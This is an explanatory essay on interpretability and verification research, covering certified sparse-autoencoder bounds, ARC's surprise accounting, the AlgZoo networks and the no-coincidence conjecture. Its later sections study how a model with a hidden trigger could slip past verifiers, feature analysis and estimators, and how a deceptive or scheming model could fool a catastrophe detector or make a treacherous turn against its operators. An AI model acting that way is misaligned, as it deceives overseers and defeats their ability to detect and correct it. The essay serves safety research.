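For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the verifier typically certified a δ below 1. Ladner and Althoff note that the model's own activations moved by similar amounts under the same changes, so even this error could be as large as the effect of a paraphrase. The gap grows in later layers, where they consider it arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. The errors found by the search also increase, so the growth is not due only to a loose verifier. Transcoders generally have larger gaps than autoencoders, which is unsurprising because their task is harder.

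The method also works on a much larger dictionary. For a Llama 3.2 autoencoder with 131,072 features, of which 32 are active at a time, the median worst-case error at layer 1 was between 0.055 and 0.225 for minor changes. For major changes, it was between 0.19 and 1.9, and the verifier couldn't determine, for 131,037 of the features, whether they would be active. A verifier can therefore bound the numerical error without being able to determine, for almost all features, whether an auditor would see them.

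### Training for faithfulness

Ladner and Althoff also retrained the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 to make it easier to certify. As in certified training, they penalised the range of errors that the verifier's bounds allow as well as the error on ordinary sentences. Retraining reduced the certified bound by about 90 percent. The average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, so the smaller bound did not come from activating more features.

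The remaining bound is large. Its median is about 50, and it exceeds 870 for a quarter of the test sentences, even though the median box extends only 0.7 in each direction. Retraining also made the autoencoder slightly worse at reproducing unmodified sentences. In a separate experiment with boxes of equal size, retraining cut the median bound from 320 to 95 at a radius of 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 at a radius of 0.01.

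Only two or three of the 20 most active features are provably retained across the whole box. A feature counts as retained if, given the verifier's bounds, fewer than 20 others could match or overtake it. This count is a lower bound, so more features may be retained.

Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number to GPT-2 itself, whose prediction changes for 21 percent of minor paraphrases. A faithful substitute should show different features when the model computes something different, so changed features do not prove that the substitute is unfaithful. But the 21 percent comes from real sentences, while the feature counts come from boxes, and a certified error of 50 is large enough that the substitute could be at fault. Comparing the features with the model's own activations on the same real paraphrases would help separate the two causes.

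### From one layer to a whole model

Each of these certificates covers one layer, and only for activations inside a box built from those recorded at that layer. A paraphrase that the researchers didn't record may produce activations outside that box. Ladner and Althoff propose linking the layers by proving that everything leaving one layer's box lands inside the next layer's box. A chain of such proofs from the prompt to the output would cover every input in the original set.

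At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small for this. Enlarging them would make the certified error much larger. In the experiment with boxes of equal size, increasing the radius fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, raised the median certified error of the retrained autoencoders from 95 to about 18,000. Ladner and Althoff suggest either using more computation to tighten the bounds or retraining parts of the language model to make it more robust. With retraining, the certificate would apply to a modified model, whose capabilities might differ from the original's.

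Even a complete chain would leave the names of the features unchecked. Another language model usually writes these names after looking at texts that activate each feature, and the definition of δ-equivalence doesn't include them. In the running example, someone could label the unit that responds to positive inputs "x is negative", and the certified error would still be 0.05. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Heap and colleagues in which automatic labels received similar scores whether the autoencoders were trained on random, untrained language models or on real ones. To prove that a label is correct, someone would first have to define the concept precisely enough to test it on every input, which is no easier for a label such as "cellular processes" than for "cat".

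## How can we tell whether an explanation is complete?

An explanation can be right about every part of a network it mentions and still account for little of what the network does. Suppose a network chooses one of ten positions and is right 95 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A researcher finds a unit that keeps track of the largest number so far, removes it, and finds that accuracy falls sharply. This shows that the unit matters, but a network could contain such a unit and still be right only half the time, so the unit alone doesn't explain the 95 percent accuracy.

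ARC's *AlgZoo*, an essay that accompanies a collection of tiny trained networks, proposes a stricter standard, which is that an explanation of a network's performance must produce a mechanistic estimate of it. For ten positions, the estimate before any analysis would be 10 percent, and a good explanation should bring it close to 95 percent. ARC judges these estimates either by their squared error for a given amount of computation or by surprise accounting, which measures how much remains unexplained.

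### Surprise accounting

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. Surprise accounting adds two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

One term, the surprise of the explanation, counts the facts in it that could have turned out otherwise, such as a pattern that happens to hold among the weights. The other term measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows the explanation. A vague explanation takes few bits but leaves most of the behaviour surprising. Listing every output removes all the surprise from the behaviour, but the list takes as many bits as it saves.

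ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The same eight true-or-false inputs feed two trees of the same shape, each with seven AND and OR gates. A final gate combines the outputs of the two trees, and some of the connections have NOT gates. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on every input.

| What someone has noticed | Cost of the explanation | Estimated chance of TRUE | Surprise that remains | Total |
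|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 50% | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 75% | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 bits | 78.125% | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 bits | 100% | 0 bits | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could give TRUE or FALSE. If the outputs were independent coin flips, getting TRUE every time would carry 256 bits of surprise.

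An OR gate returns TRUE if at least one of its two inputs is TRUE, which happens three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

There is a pattern in the NOT gates too. Each input enters one tree through a NOT gate and the other without one, and all later connections match. This makes 15 comparisons at 1 bit each. Corresponding values in the two trees therefore start with a correlation of −1. Their outputs stay opposite if the corresponding gates are of different types, but if the gates are of the same type, the correlation disappears on average. Someone who still treats the AND and OR gates as random therefore expects the correlation to halve at each of the three layers, which leaves −0.125 at the final gate. The estimated chance of TRUE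 rises only to 78.125 percent, so the 15 bits used for the pattern save about 15.1 bits.

The last pattern is that every AND in one tree corresponds to an OR in the other. Noticing this for the seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits. The pattern makes one tree the exact negation of the other. For example, if one tree computed "a AND b", the other would compute "(NOT a) OR (NOT b)", which is TRUE exactly when "a AND b" is FALSE. One of the trees is always TRUE, so the final OR is too.

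Adding the pattern of NOT gates to the explanation barely changed the total surprise, but the last step depends on that pattern. An automatic search that kept only large improvements would have stopped at about 107 bits. This matters because ARC hopes to find explanations automatically, by starting with a general explanation that has adjustable parameters and tuning them during training to minimise total surprise.

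A further pattern might reduce even a low total, so ARC tests whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total with the amount of optimisation that went into the behaviour, also in bits. A process applies k bits of optimisation if it picks out something that only one in 2ᵏ random candidates would match. ARC built this circuit by choosing one tree at random, negating a copy of it and joining the two with an OR. Coin flips would produce the right copy and the right final gate only once in 2²³ attempts, so the optimisation also comes to 23 bits. When the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

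### Complete explanations that aren't proofs

The 23-bit explanation is also a proof, because given its patterns the circuit cannot return FALSE on any input. The 1-bit and 16-bit explanations are not proofs, since they only make TRUE more likely.

An explanation can leave almost no surprise without proving anything. ARC mentions circuits that compute a cryptographic hash function, where nobody expects to do better than treating the output as random. Suppose such a circuit hashes its eight binary inputs and returns FALSE only if the first 20 bits of the result are all zero. If the hash behaves randomly, each of the 256 input combinations has about a one in a million chance of giving FALSE, and the chance that all of them give TRUE is about 99.98 percent. Once someone has recognised the hash function, less than a thousandth of a bit of surprise remains. Yet the only known way to prove that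 the circuit always returns TRUE would be to run it on every combination, which is easy with eight inputs and impossible with 200. If a circuit with 200 inputs returned FALSE only when the first 220 bits of the result were all zero, the chance of even one FALSE would be about one in a million. The explanation could then count as complete under surprise accounting even if nobody ever found a proof.

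### Minimum description length and the reference class

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a method for choosing a model to fit data. The method picks the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to describe the data given the model. ARC compares surprise accounting with the Bayesian information criterion, a related score that also adds a penalty for complexity to a penalty for poor fit.

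Applying minimum description length to the 256 inputs and their outputs would replace the original circuit with a much simpler one that ignores its inputs and always returns TRUE. The simpler circuit summarizes the data well but doesn't explain why the original behaves as it does. Surprise accounting is a way to find that explanation while keeping the original circuit fixed. Only this kind of explanation helps with a safety question, because people use the complicated network rather than a simpler substitute.

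Both methods need a starting assumption about what is likely. In the worked example, noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit only because ARC assumed that every gate was either an AND or an OR, with equal probability. This imagined population of circuits is called the reference class, and a different one would give different totals. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, noticing the final OR would take 4 bits, as would noticing each of the seven matching pairs. The full explanation would then take 47 bits instead of 23.

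The ranking can change as well. With 16 random gates, the correlation between the trees would vanish after one layer, so the pattern of NOT gates would save no bits on its own. An explanation that includes the pattern would total about 125 bits, compared with 110 for the OR gate alone. Someone could also choose a reference class in which every circuit consists of a tree and its negation. Describing the pattern would then take no bits, so an explanation that merely assumed the answer would look excellent.

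ARC has conceded that its choice was somewhat arbitrary, that this is an obstacle to a formal theory, and that the core problem is unresolved. It also wants to allow explanations that use several reference classes, or even subjective ones that don't correspond to exact probabilities, which makes a formal definition even harder.

The number of inputs is another arbitrary choice. In the running example, the heuristic argument that ignored the relation between the hidden units gave an 8 percent chance that y exceeds 1.2. Each independent input on which y stays below 1.2 therefore adds log₂(1/0.92), or about 0.12, bits of surprise. A thousand such inputs add 120 bits and a million add 120,000, although the explanation is equally wrong in both cases. Stating that the two first-layer weights have opposite signs takes about 1 bit and removes all the remaining surprise. The Boolean circuit has exactly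 256 inputs, but a network with continuous inputs has no such fixed number.

One possible remedy is to require an explanation to specify its own reference class, and to count that description toward the explanation's length. The Alignment Research Center researcher connects this idea with sophistication, a measure from the theory of computation. Roughly, the sophistication of an object is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object looks like a typical member. For the Boolean circuit, the program would be "choose a tree at random, negate a copy and join them with an OR". *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that an explanation of a trained network would similarly describe a structured distribution of weights from which the actual weights look like a random draw.

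This would stop people from choosing a convenient reference class without a penalty. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for a network with billions of weights but could easily exceed 23 bits.

### Three small trained networks

The *AlgZoo* networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily perform the tasks these networks learned, so a full account of a language model would have to explain computations at least this hard.

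ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a list of d hidden values, h. After each number x, the network updates the list:

h_new = ReLU(W₁h + W₂x).

After the last number, a third set of weights turns the list into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The inputs are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. ARC calls a network fully understood when a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy has a total surprise no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

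The smallest of the three networks has 10 parameters and two hidden units. It takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to find the smaller one, which it gets wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. Because it uses only ReLU and has no bias terms, the difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The coefficients are positive and differ across six wedge-shaped regions of the input space. In four regions, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, so the coefficients there must be almost equal.

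The weights show that all of this holds. ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs of the parameters and the sizes of four of them, and 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in four of the six regions. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within 1 part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits per region and brings the total to about 40. From this near-equality, ARC calculated an error rate of one in 2π × 2¹¹, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

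ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding, because training plausibly needed about 40 bits of optimisation to make the coefficients so nearly equal. That comparison is looser than in the Boolean example, where ARC built the circuit and knew exactly how many bits of optimisation it had used. Nobody knows the exact number for a trained network, but it can't be more than the number of bits its weights take up.

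Using the explanation to build a network provides stronger evidence. ARC built a network of the same size by hand, and it makes no errors. After x₀, its hidden values are ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), the same two units as in the running example. After x₁, they are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and whichever is positive shows which number is smaller.

The next network has 32 parameters and four hidden units, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5 percent of the time. A version built by hand reaches 99.99 percent. Checking every region separately would already take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. The resulting estimate is about as good as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the smaller one.

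The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. Checking every region is infeasible, because 16 units over ten steps make 160 on-or-off choices and so up to 2¹⁶⁰ regions, though many of these combinations can't occur. But the weights take up only about 14,000 bits at 32 bits each, and a full understanding may not require more than that.

ARC looked for features instead and found clear ones. One unit holds the largest number seen before the latest one, or zero if all were negative. Another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. A third gives the overall maximum minus the latest number, and two more give the same difference with one earlier number left out of the maximum. Such a "leave-one-out" maximum equals the overall maximum unless the omitted number is the largest, in which case it equals the second-largest. ARC showed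 that this strategy can work by building a network with 22 hidden units that uses all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99 percent of the time.

This is a good result by the usual standards of interpretability, because it identifies features, derives them from the weights and leads to a working network. But it covers only 5 of the 16 units, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that are harder to separate. Most of the trained network's units also have no counterpart in the network that ARC built. The descriptions are approximate, and nobody has worked out how their errors add up. ARC therefore had no adequate estimate of the accuracy when it published the networks, and it challenged others to find one that matches sampling.

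Sampling is hard to beat here because the network is so small. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications. A thousand runs take about 3 million, which is trivial for a computer, and typically give an estimate of the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points.

### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

Several readers attempted the challenge. One described four of the units with a formula that captures 99.2 percent of the variation in their activations, but had not yet looked at ten of the others.

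Keane found that removing almost any unit severely damaged the accuracy, so the network depends on nearly all of them. Keane also set every input except the two largest to zero, which raised the accuracy to 100 percent and made the mechanism easier to see. The hidden values follow a spiral over time, and the angle along the spiral encodes a position. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number or the second-largest came first.

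This account may well be correct, but it comes from inputs on which the network makes no mistakes. On ordinary inputs the network is wrong 4.7 percent of the time, and those mistakes must involve the other eight numbers. Estimating the accuracy from the simplified case would give 100 percent. About 20 random runs of the network would give an equally small squared error on average, so by this measure the account, though detailed and plausible, is no more useful than those runs.

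In the discussion of *AlgZoo*, another participant told Keane that the explanation still needed to derive the correlations from the weights instead of from observed runs. Keane then found that the set of active ReLU units is quite stable once a large number has arrived, so the remaining steps can be combined into a single linear operation for each pair of positions. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94 to 98 percent of the variation in the scores. Keane wasn't sure that this analysis answered the challenge, and it still doesn't provide an estimate of the accuracy on ordinary inputs.

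Nobody appears to have published a solution as of October 2026. ARC had said it would consider matching sampling on most of the larger *AlgZoo* networks a major breakthrough.

### What has to be explained

Completeness also depends on which facts need an explanation. A language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" has memorised a fact about its training data, and there may be no deeper reason for its output. ARC accepts a lookup table as the explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

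In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025 argues that if an explanation may accept some facts without a reason, it is unclear where to stop. "The model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" could be accepted in the same way as "Obama follows Barack". An explanation of a model that only pretended to behave well could then be complete without mentioning the pretence.

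In a 2026 reply in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the organisation is now stricter about what an explanation may take from data. It may take facts about the outside world, but it has to account for everything that follows from computation alone. For instance, it should be possible to work out from a chess program's weights how much less often it wins against a given opponent after losing its queen. The facts taken from data should also be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" corresponds to a tiny part of a model, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC expects the explanation of a trillion-parameter network to have roughly a trillion parameters.

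The new position answers the objection in principle, but it demands much more, because any unexplained behaviour of a purely computational system now counts as a failure. The 432-parameter network is such a system, since its inputs are random numbers from a known distribution, and its accuracy remains unexplained. *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives an example from a far larger model, noting that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. The essay argues that an explanation very probably exists, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding such explanations is tractable.

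### Three yardsticks compared

Compact proofs suggest another measure of understanding, which is how short a proof can be while still giving a tight bound. That makes three yardsticks:

| Yardstick | What it rewards | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length against tightness | A guarantee close to the truth that is quick to check | A formal statement and a valid proof | It penalises small errors that normally cancel but that nobody can bound |
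| Total surprise | An account that leaves few coincidences | A reference class and a count of the optimisation | The count depends on arbitrary choices |
| Squared error against computation | An accurate number at low cost | The true answer, usually from very heavy sampling | A correct number can come from a wrong explanation |

ARC regards the two parts of total surprise as counterparts of proof length and tightness. Both parts are measured in bits, so they can be added into one score, whereas there is no fixed rate at which a shorter proof makes up for a looser bound. In the max-of-K experiment, for example, the cubic proof and the brute-force proof were simply different compromises between length and tightness.

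Squared error is the easiest measure to apply. It needs no reference class, and outsiders can compete on it, as they do in AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. ARC averages the error over copies of the network with random noise in their weights, or over networks trained from different random seeds, because an estimate for a single network could be close by luck. If an estimator still does worse than sampling after receiving an explanation, ARC concludes that the explanation omits some of the network's structure. Matching sampling doesn't show that the explanation is complete. ARC generally considers matching sampling easier than reaching a full understanding, and it now concentrates on the easier goal. Wu and colleagues conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match any estimation procedure, given the network's training history. If so, an explanation whose estimates match plain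 random sampling but are less accurate than a cleverer procedure's would still be incomplete.

The measures disagree sharply on the Boolean circuit. Running all 256 inputs gives a perfectly tight proof, but under surprise accounting it is no better than having no explanation. Sampling does even better on squared error, because the output never varies, so a single run gives the exact average. The explanation based on the OR gate removes more than half of the surprise, but its estimate of 75 percent is much less accurate than the estimate from that single run.

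Whether an explanation scores well can also depend on which quantity it is used to estimate. In the running example, treating the hidden units as independent gives a squared error of zero for the average output, but not for how often y exceeds 1.2.

None of the three measures of completeness depends on whether people can understand the explanation. ARC expects that its explanations could be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, and that an algorithm would read them instead. An explanation that is complete in this sense could be used to estimate how often a model fails even if nobody understands why it fails.

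Squared error can be badly misleading for rare failures. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses the example of a lock that opens on exactly one of a million combinations. Someone who guesses that the lock never opens has a squared error of only 10⁻¹². Sampling needs about a million runs to do as well, so the guess would appear to beat any smaller test, even though it took no work. Under surprise accounting, by contrast, an explanation that gives an event zero probability leaves infinite surprise the first time the event happens. An estimate of one in a billion leaves about 30 bits per occurrence, instead of the 20 that the true rate would leave. A developer who reports the squared error of an estimated failure rate should therefore also report the ratio between the estimate and the true rate, on failures common enough to measure.

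## Could rare or hidden dangerous behaviour escape all three?

The hardest case is a model that behaves well on every tested input but badly on a rare kind of input. The bad behaviour may depend on a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a combination of circumstances that arises only after release.

A small extension of the running example has such a trigger. The network receives 40 more inputs, b₁ to b₄₀, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it has a third hidden unit:

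y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 2 ReLU(b₁ + b₂ + … + b₄₀ − 39).

The third unit stays at 0 unless all 40 new inputs are 1, so y is normally the absolute value of x. When all 40 are 1, y is at least 2. This happens on one in 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) inputs. A tester who runs a million random inputs has less than a one in a million chance of seeing it.

### Where each method fails

A verifier that covers every allowed input finds this trigger easily. It takes the case in which the third unit is on, solves the resulting linear inequalities and returns the input with all 40 values set to 1. But a proof covers only the inputs in its specification. In a typical test input, about 20 of the 40 values are 1. If the specification lets each value in such an input change by up to 0.1, their sum can't get much above 24, so the third unit stays off and the verifier correctly proves that y ≤ 1.2 for these inputs,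 which don't include the trigger. No verifier can yet check a specification that covers every prompt to a language model. Triggers based on rounding, which Szász and colleagues showed how to build, don't exist in the real-number network that most verifiers analyse.

Someone who studies the network's activations would probably miss the third unit, because it outputs 0 on every recorded input. A sparse autoencoder trained on those activations can reconstruct them just as accurately without a feature for that unit. Removing the unit changes none of the recorded outputs, so a search for a small circuit discards it. Anyone can find the trigger by reading the weights of a network with only three hidden units, but a large model may spread the same computation over thousands of units. Audits in which researchers uncovered a planted goal are weak evidence about this case unless the goal was equally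 well hidden.

A heuristic estimator that treats the 40 inputs as independent multiplies 40 factors of one half and gets the exact failure rate. Covariance propagation, which treats the sum of the inputs as Gaussian, estimates that the third unit is active with a probability of about one in a billion. This is a thousand times too high, but it still shows that the unit can switch on.

The estimator fails when the 40 values are related in a way that nobody has pointed out. Suppose an earlier part of the network sets them all to 1 on one input in a million and otherwise makes them behave like coin flips. The true failure rate is one in a million, but an estimator that assumes independence returns one in 1.1 trillion. Tracking pairs of values hardly helps, because any two have a correlation of only 0.000001, so the estimator needs information about the common cause.

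A single trigger that nobody knows about can therefore escape all three methods, because it is likely to be missing from the specification, the features and the arguments given to the estimator. Since the methods can all fail for the same reason, three clean results are weaker evidence than they would be from independent checks.

### Building the explanation during training

ARC's answer to structure that nobody has pointed out is to record it as it forms. The Alignment Research Center describes a plan with four steps:

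1. Monitor training to detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert that structure into advice for an estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the likely inputs, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Train the model further to reduce that estimate.

In the extended example, an observer could see the training steps that gave the third unit its 40 equal weights, even if the unit never became active afterwards.

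The plan uses different standards of evidence for the model and for the world. It allows sampling to estimate how often users ask for homework help, because nothing has optimised that fact to mislead anyone. Training has optimised the weights to produce behaviour that looks good to people, so ARC's rule against generalising from samples still applies to them. Examining one unit at a time is also not enough, because deception could depend on how harmless units interact. ARC wants to divide the model into simple, independent pieces.

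The third step also requires a way to recognise a catastrophe. ARC suggests a "catastrophe detector", such as a group of AI models that investigates each output at length. This may be too slow to check every output once the model is deployed, but an estimator could analyse the model and the detector together as one large computation. The scheme would also involve searching for inputs that make catastrophes more likely and training the model to behave well on them. ARC acknowledges that a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it.

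The fourth step creates another risk. Training a model to reduce an estimate favours safe weights, but it also favours weights for which the estimate is too low. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate during this training, and nobody has built one for a trained language model.

Building the explanation during training also requires access to the training process from the beginning. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by former ARC researcher Matolcsi, describes a laboratory that no longer trains models from scratch and only trains an existing one further. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and the laboratory might have to train a new model.

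### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The Alignment Research Center's other proposal is to check whether each new output arises for the usual reasons. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The two predictions can look identical, so the only way to tell the cases apart is by how the model arrives at its prediction.

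Matolcsi's essay *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a method that starts from a large and varied dataset on which the model's outputs look good. An algorithm finds an explanation for those outputs. For each new input, it checks whether the same explanation accounts for the new output, and raises an alarm if it doesn't. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the ARC researcher Mark Xu, describes the hope that such alarms could warn of a "treacherous turn", in which a model that has always behaved well suddenly acts against its operators.

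For rare triggers, this has an advantage over estimating a probability, because nobody has to find the trigger in advance or know how rare it is. In the extended example, the explanation for ordinary inputs is that the first two units compute the absolute value of x and the third is off. When the trigger appears, the third unit switches on and the explanation no longer holds.

But a new mechanism isn't always dangerous. If the original dataset contains only positive values of x, the second unit is always off, and the first negative input will raise an alarm even though the output is correct. Large models are often used in new situations, so such a detector could produce far too many false alarms. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi listed false alarms among the most serious objections to ARC's plans.

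The method can also miss a dangerous output if the original explanation is too general. Suppose an AI system guards the diamond, and the cameras' picture of it is explained by saying that the system is competent and wants them to show a diamond. Tampering with the cameras fits this explanation as well as honest protection does. Matolcsi points out that people can't simply avoid explanations based on goals. For example, we expect food in a shop because competent employees stock the shelves, even if we don't know how they do it. It is unclear how much an explanation can rely on goals before it fails to distinguish protecting the diamond from faking the picture.

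Mechanistic anomaly detection is still more an idea than a method. The Alignment Research Center researcher who describes the four-step plan writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, published by the research group EleutherAI in 2025, tested a simpler version. The researchers trained detectors to flag inputs whose internal features differed substantially from those in the training environment. The detectors worked very well on some tasks but not on all. Because they measured how unusual a model's features were and did not check an explanation, the results are weak evidence about whether ARC's version would work.

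### The no-coincidence conjecture

Both proposals assume that an explanation exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases this assumption on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs.

A circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has about a million possible inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random function, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should do so. The probability that none do is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. If none do, the circuit should therefore have some structure that explains why. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit always turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

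The general version replaces 30 bits with 3n and ten zeros with n. The conjecture is that there is a checking program that reads a circuit and a hint, and that meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with no such case, some hint makes the program accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no hint makes the program accept.

The hint's length and the program's running time can grow only polynomially with the size of the circuit, so the program cannot try every input.

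If the second condition required 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that equality, which would mean, for example, that every 3-SAT problem without a solution has a short proof that it has none. The 1 percent allowance lets the program accept arguments that are merely plausible. If a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the others, the chance that it has no such case is about 37 percent, instead of almost zero. The program may have to accept all circuits of this kind, even though most of them contain one.

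The conjecture matters for safety because "no input of this kind ever gives an output of that kind" has the same form as a claim that a model never misbehaves. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) argue in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC has said that a disproof might change its research direction.

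Even a proof of the conjecture would leave a large gap in detecting rare triggers. The program has to reject most random circuits, but it may accept a highly structured circuit with one hidden exception. For example, it could accept a circuit that flips every bit except on a single pair of inputs, because of the obvious structure, and still satisfy the conjecture. The conjecture also doesn't provide a way to find the hints.

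### What researchers have learned since 2025

Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. Part of its motivation is now better supported, because Gay and colleagues proved in 2025 that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson cite this result as the reason to believe the property is rare.

In March 2025, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* showed that the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself under an extra assumption. The method is to run the checker on a circuit, convert the circuit into a related one and run the checker again. Each round is assumed to catch at least a fixed share of the remaining false acceptances. If that share is 10 percent, 22 rounds reduce false acceptances from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, though the running time may grow extremely fast. An ARC researcher found the stronger version plausible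 but saw no reason why this assumption should hold. The author leans towards thinking the conjecture false. However, a disproof would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, so it is unlikely to come soon even if the author is right.

Dunbar and Aaronson studied this question in neural networks with random weights. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they showed that different inputs give nearly independent outputs, provided the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over Gaussian inputs. ReLU's average is 0.399, and in deep ReLU networks the outputs for different inputs become more and more alike. Subtracting that average fixes the problem. Tanh, an S-shaped function centred on zero, already averages zero. The remaining dependence between outputs is larger than in reversible circuits, and removing it might require exponentially wide networks.

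They then proposed a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. It replaces the pattern of zeros with the question of whether any input of 1s and −1s gives an entirely negative output. They take no position on whether this version is true, and it seems to need a correction as written. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output. If the outputs behave as though they were independent, about 37 percent of random networks have no input that gives one, so a checker that accepts all of these networks can't also reject 99 percent of random networks. Having no such input would be rare again if only the first half of the outputs had to be negative.

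Other, informal evidence comes from Neyman, an ARC researcher, who reports that small reversible circuits generated to have the property also had obvious structure that explained it. Such structure could be harder to find in larger circuits.

The Hadamard conjecture may be a counterexample to the broader principle. It states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi writes that ARC could find no simple heuristic argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

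The principle also doesn't imply that every rare event has a reason. Hilton, also at ARC, explains that 10 bits are enough to specify any of about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1 percent chance of happening, about ten should happen by chance. Only a much larger number would need an explanation. By the same reasoning, a model might fail on a few odd inputs by chance. An estimator could include these failures in its default failure rate, but it would need an explanation to account for a trigger that training had built into the model.

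### Would an explanation include the trigger?

Even if an explanation exists, an algorithm still has to find it. When Matolcsi left ARC, the plan was to limit this algorithm's compute to a percentage of the compute used to train the model. Matolcsi's central objection is that nothing would direct the algorithm to use this compute on behaviour that doesn't affect training performance. If it scores explanations by how well they account for that performance, explaining a dormant trigger wouldn't raise the score.

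Rewarding the algorithm for explaining everything wouldn't work either. Matolcsi gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm searching for the deepest explanation might spend its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, before it reached anything related to deception.

One reply is that searching for an explanation is like training, which also has limited capacity but works without anyone specifying which facts the model should memorise and which it should derive. An explanation built in parallel with training should treat as basic only the facts that the model memorised. Deception would not be one of them, because a deceptive model reasons that behaving well in tests serves its goals, and an explanation of its good behaviour would have to include that reasoning.

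Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training finds a balance that suits performance, which does not necessarily remove scheming. The explanation would need a different balance that reliably covers scheming while ignoring everything else irrelevant to performance, and Matolcsi saw no way to achieve this. A catastrophe detector might indicate which parts of the model matter, but ARC had no concrete method for tracing the detector's outputs back through the model.

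The researcher who returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan no longer depends on dividing up a budget in this way, because the explanation now has to describe all the structure the model has learned. The explanation leaves out unstructured details, which the estimator works out by using more computation on a question. The researcher added that a very specific question, one that takes n bits to state, may require another n bits of advice.

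This reply shows that an explanation as large as the model has room for a trigger, but it is less convincing on whether the explanation would include one. ARC judges explanations by their average error over typical questions, and a trigger that fires on one in a trillion inputs barely changes that average. The extra advice for specific questions doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know which 40 bits to ask about. Very small probabilities could also be smaller than the estimator's own error, which the ARC researcher who raised the problem of false alarms considers equally serious.

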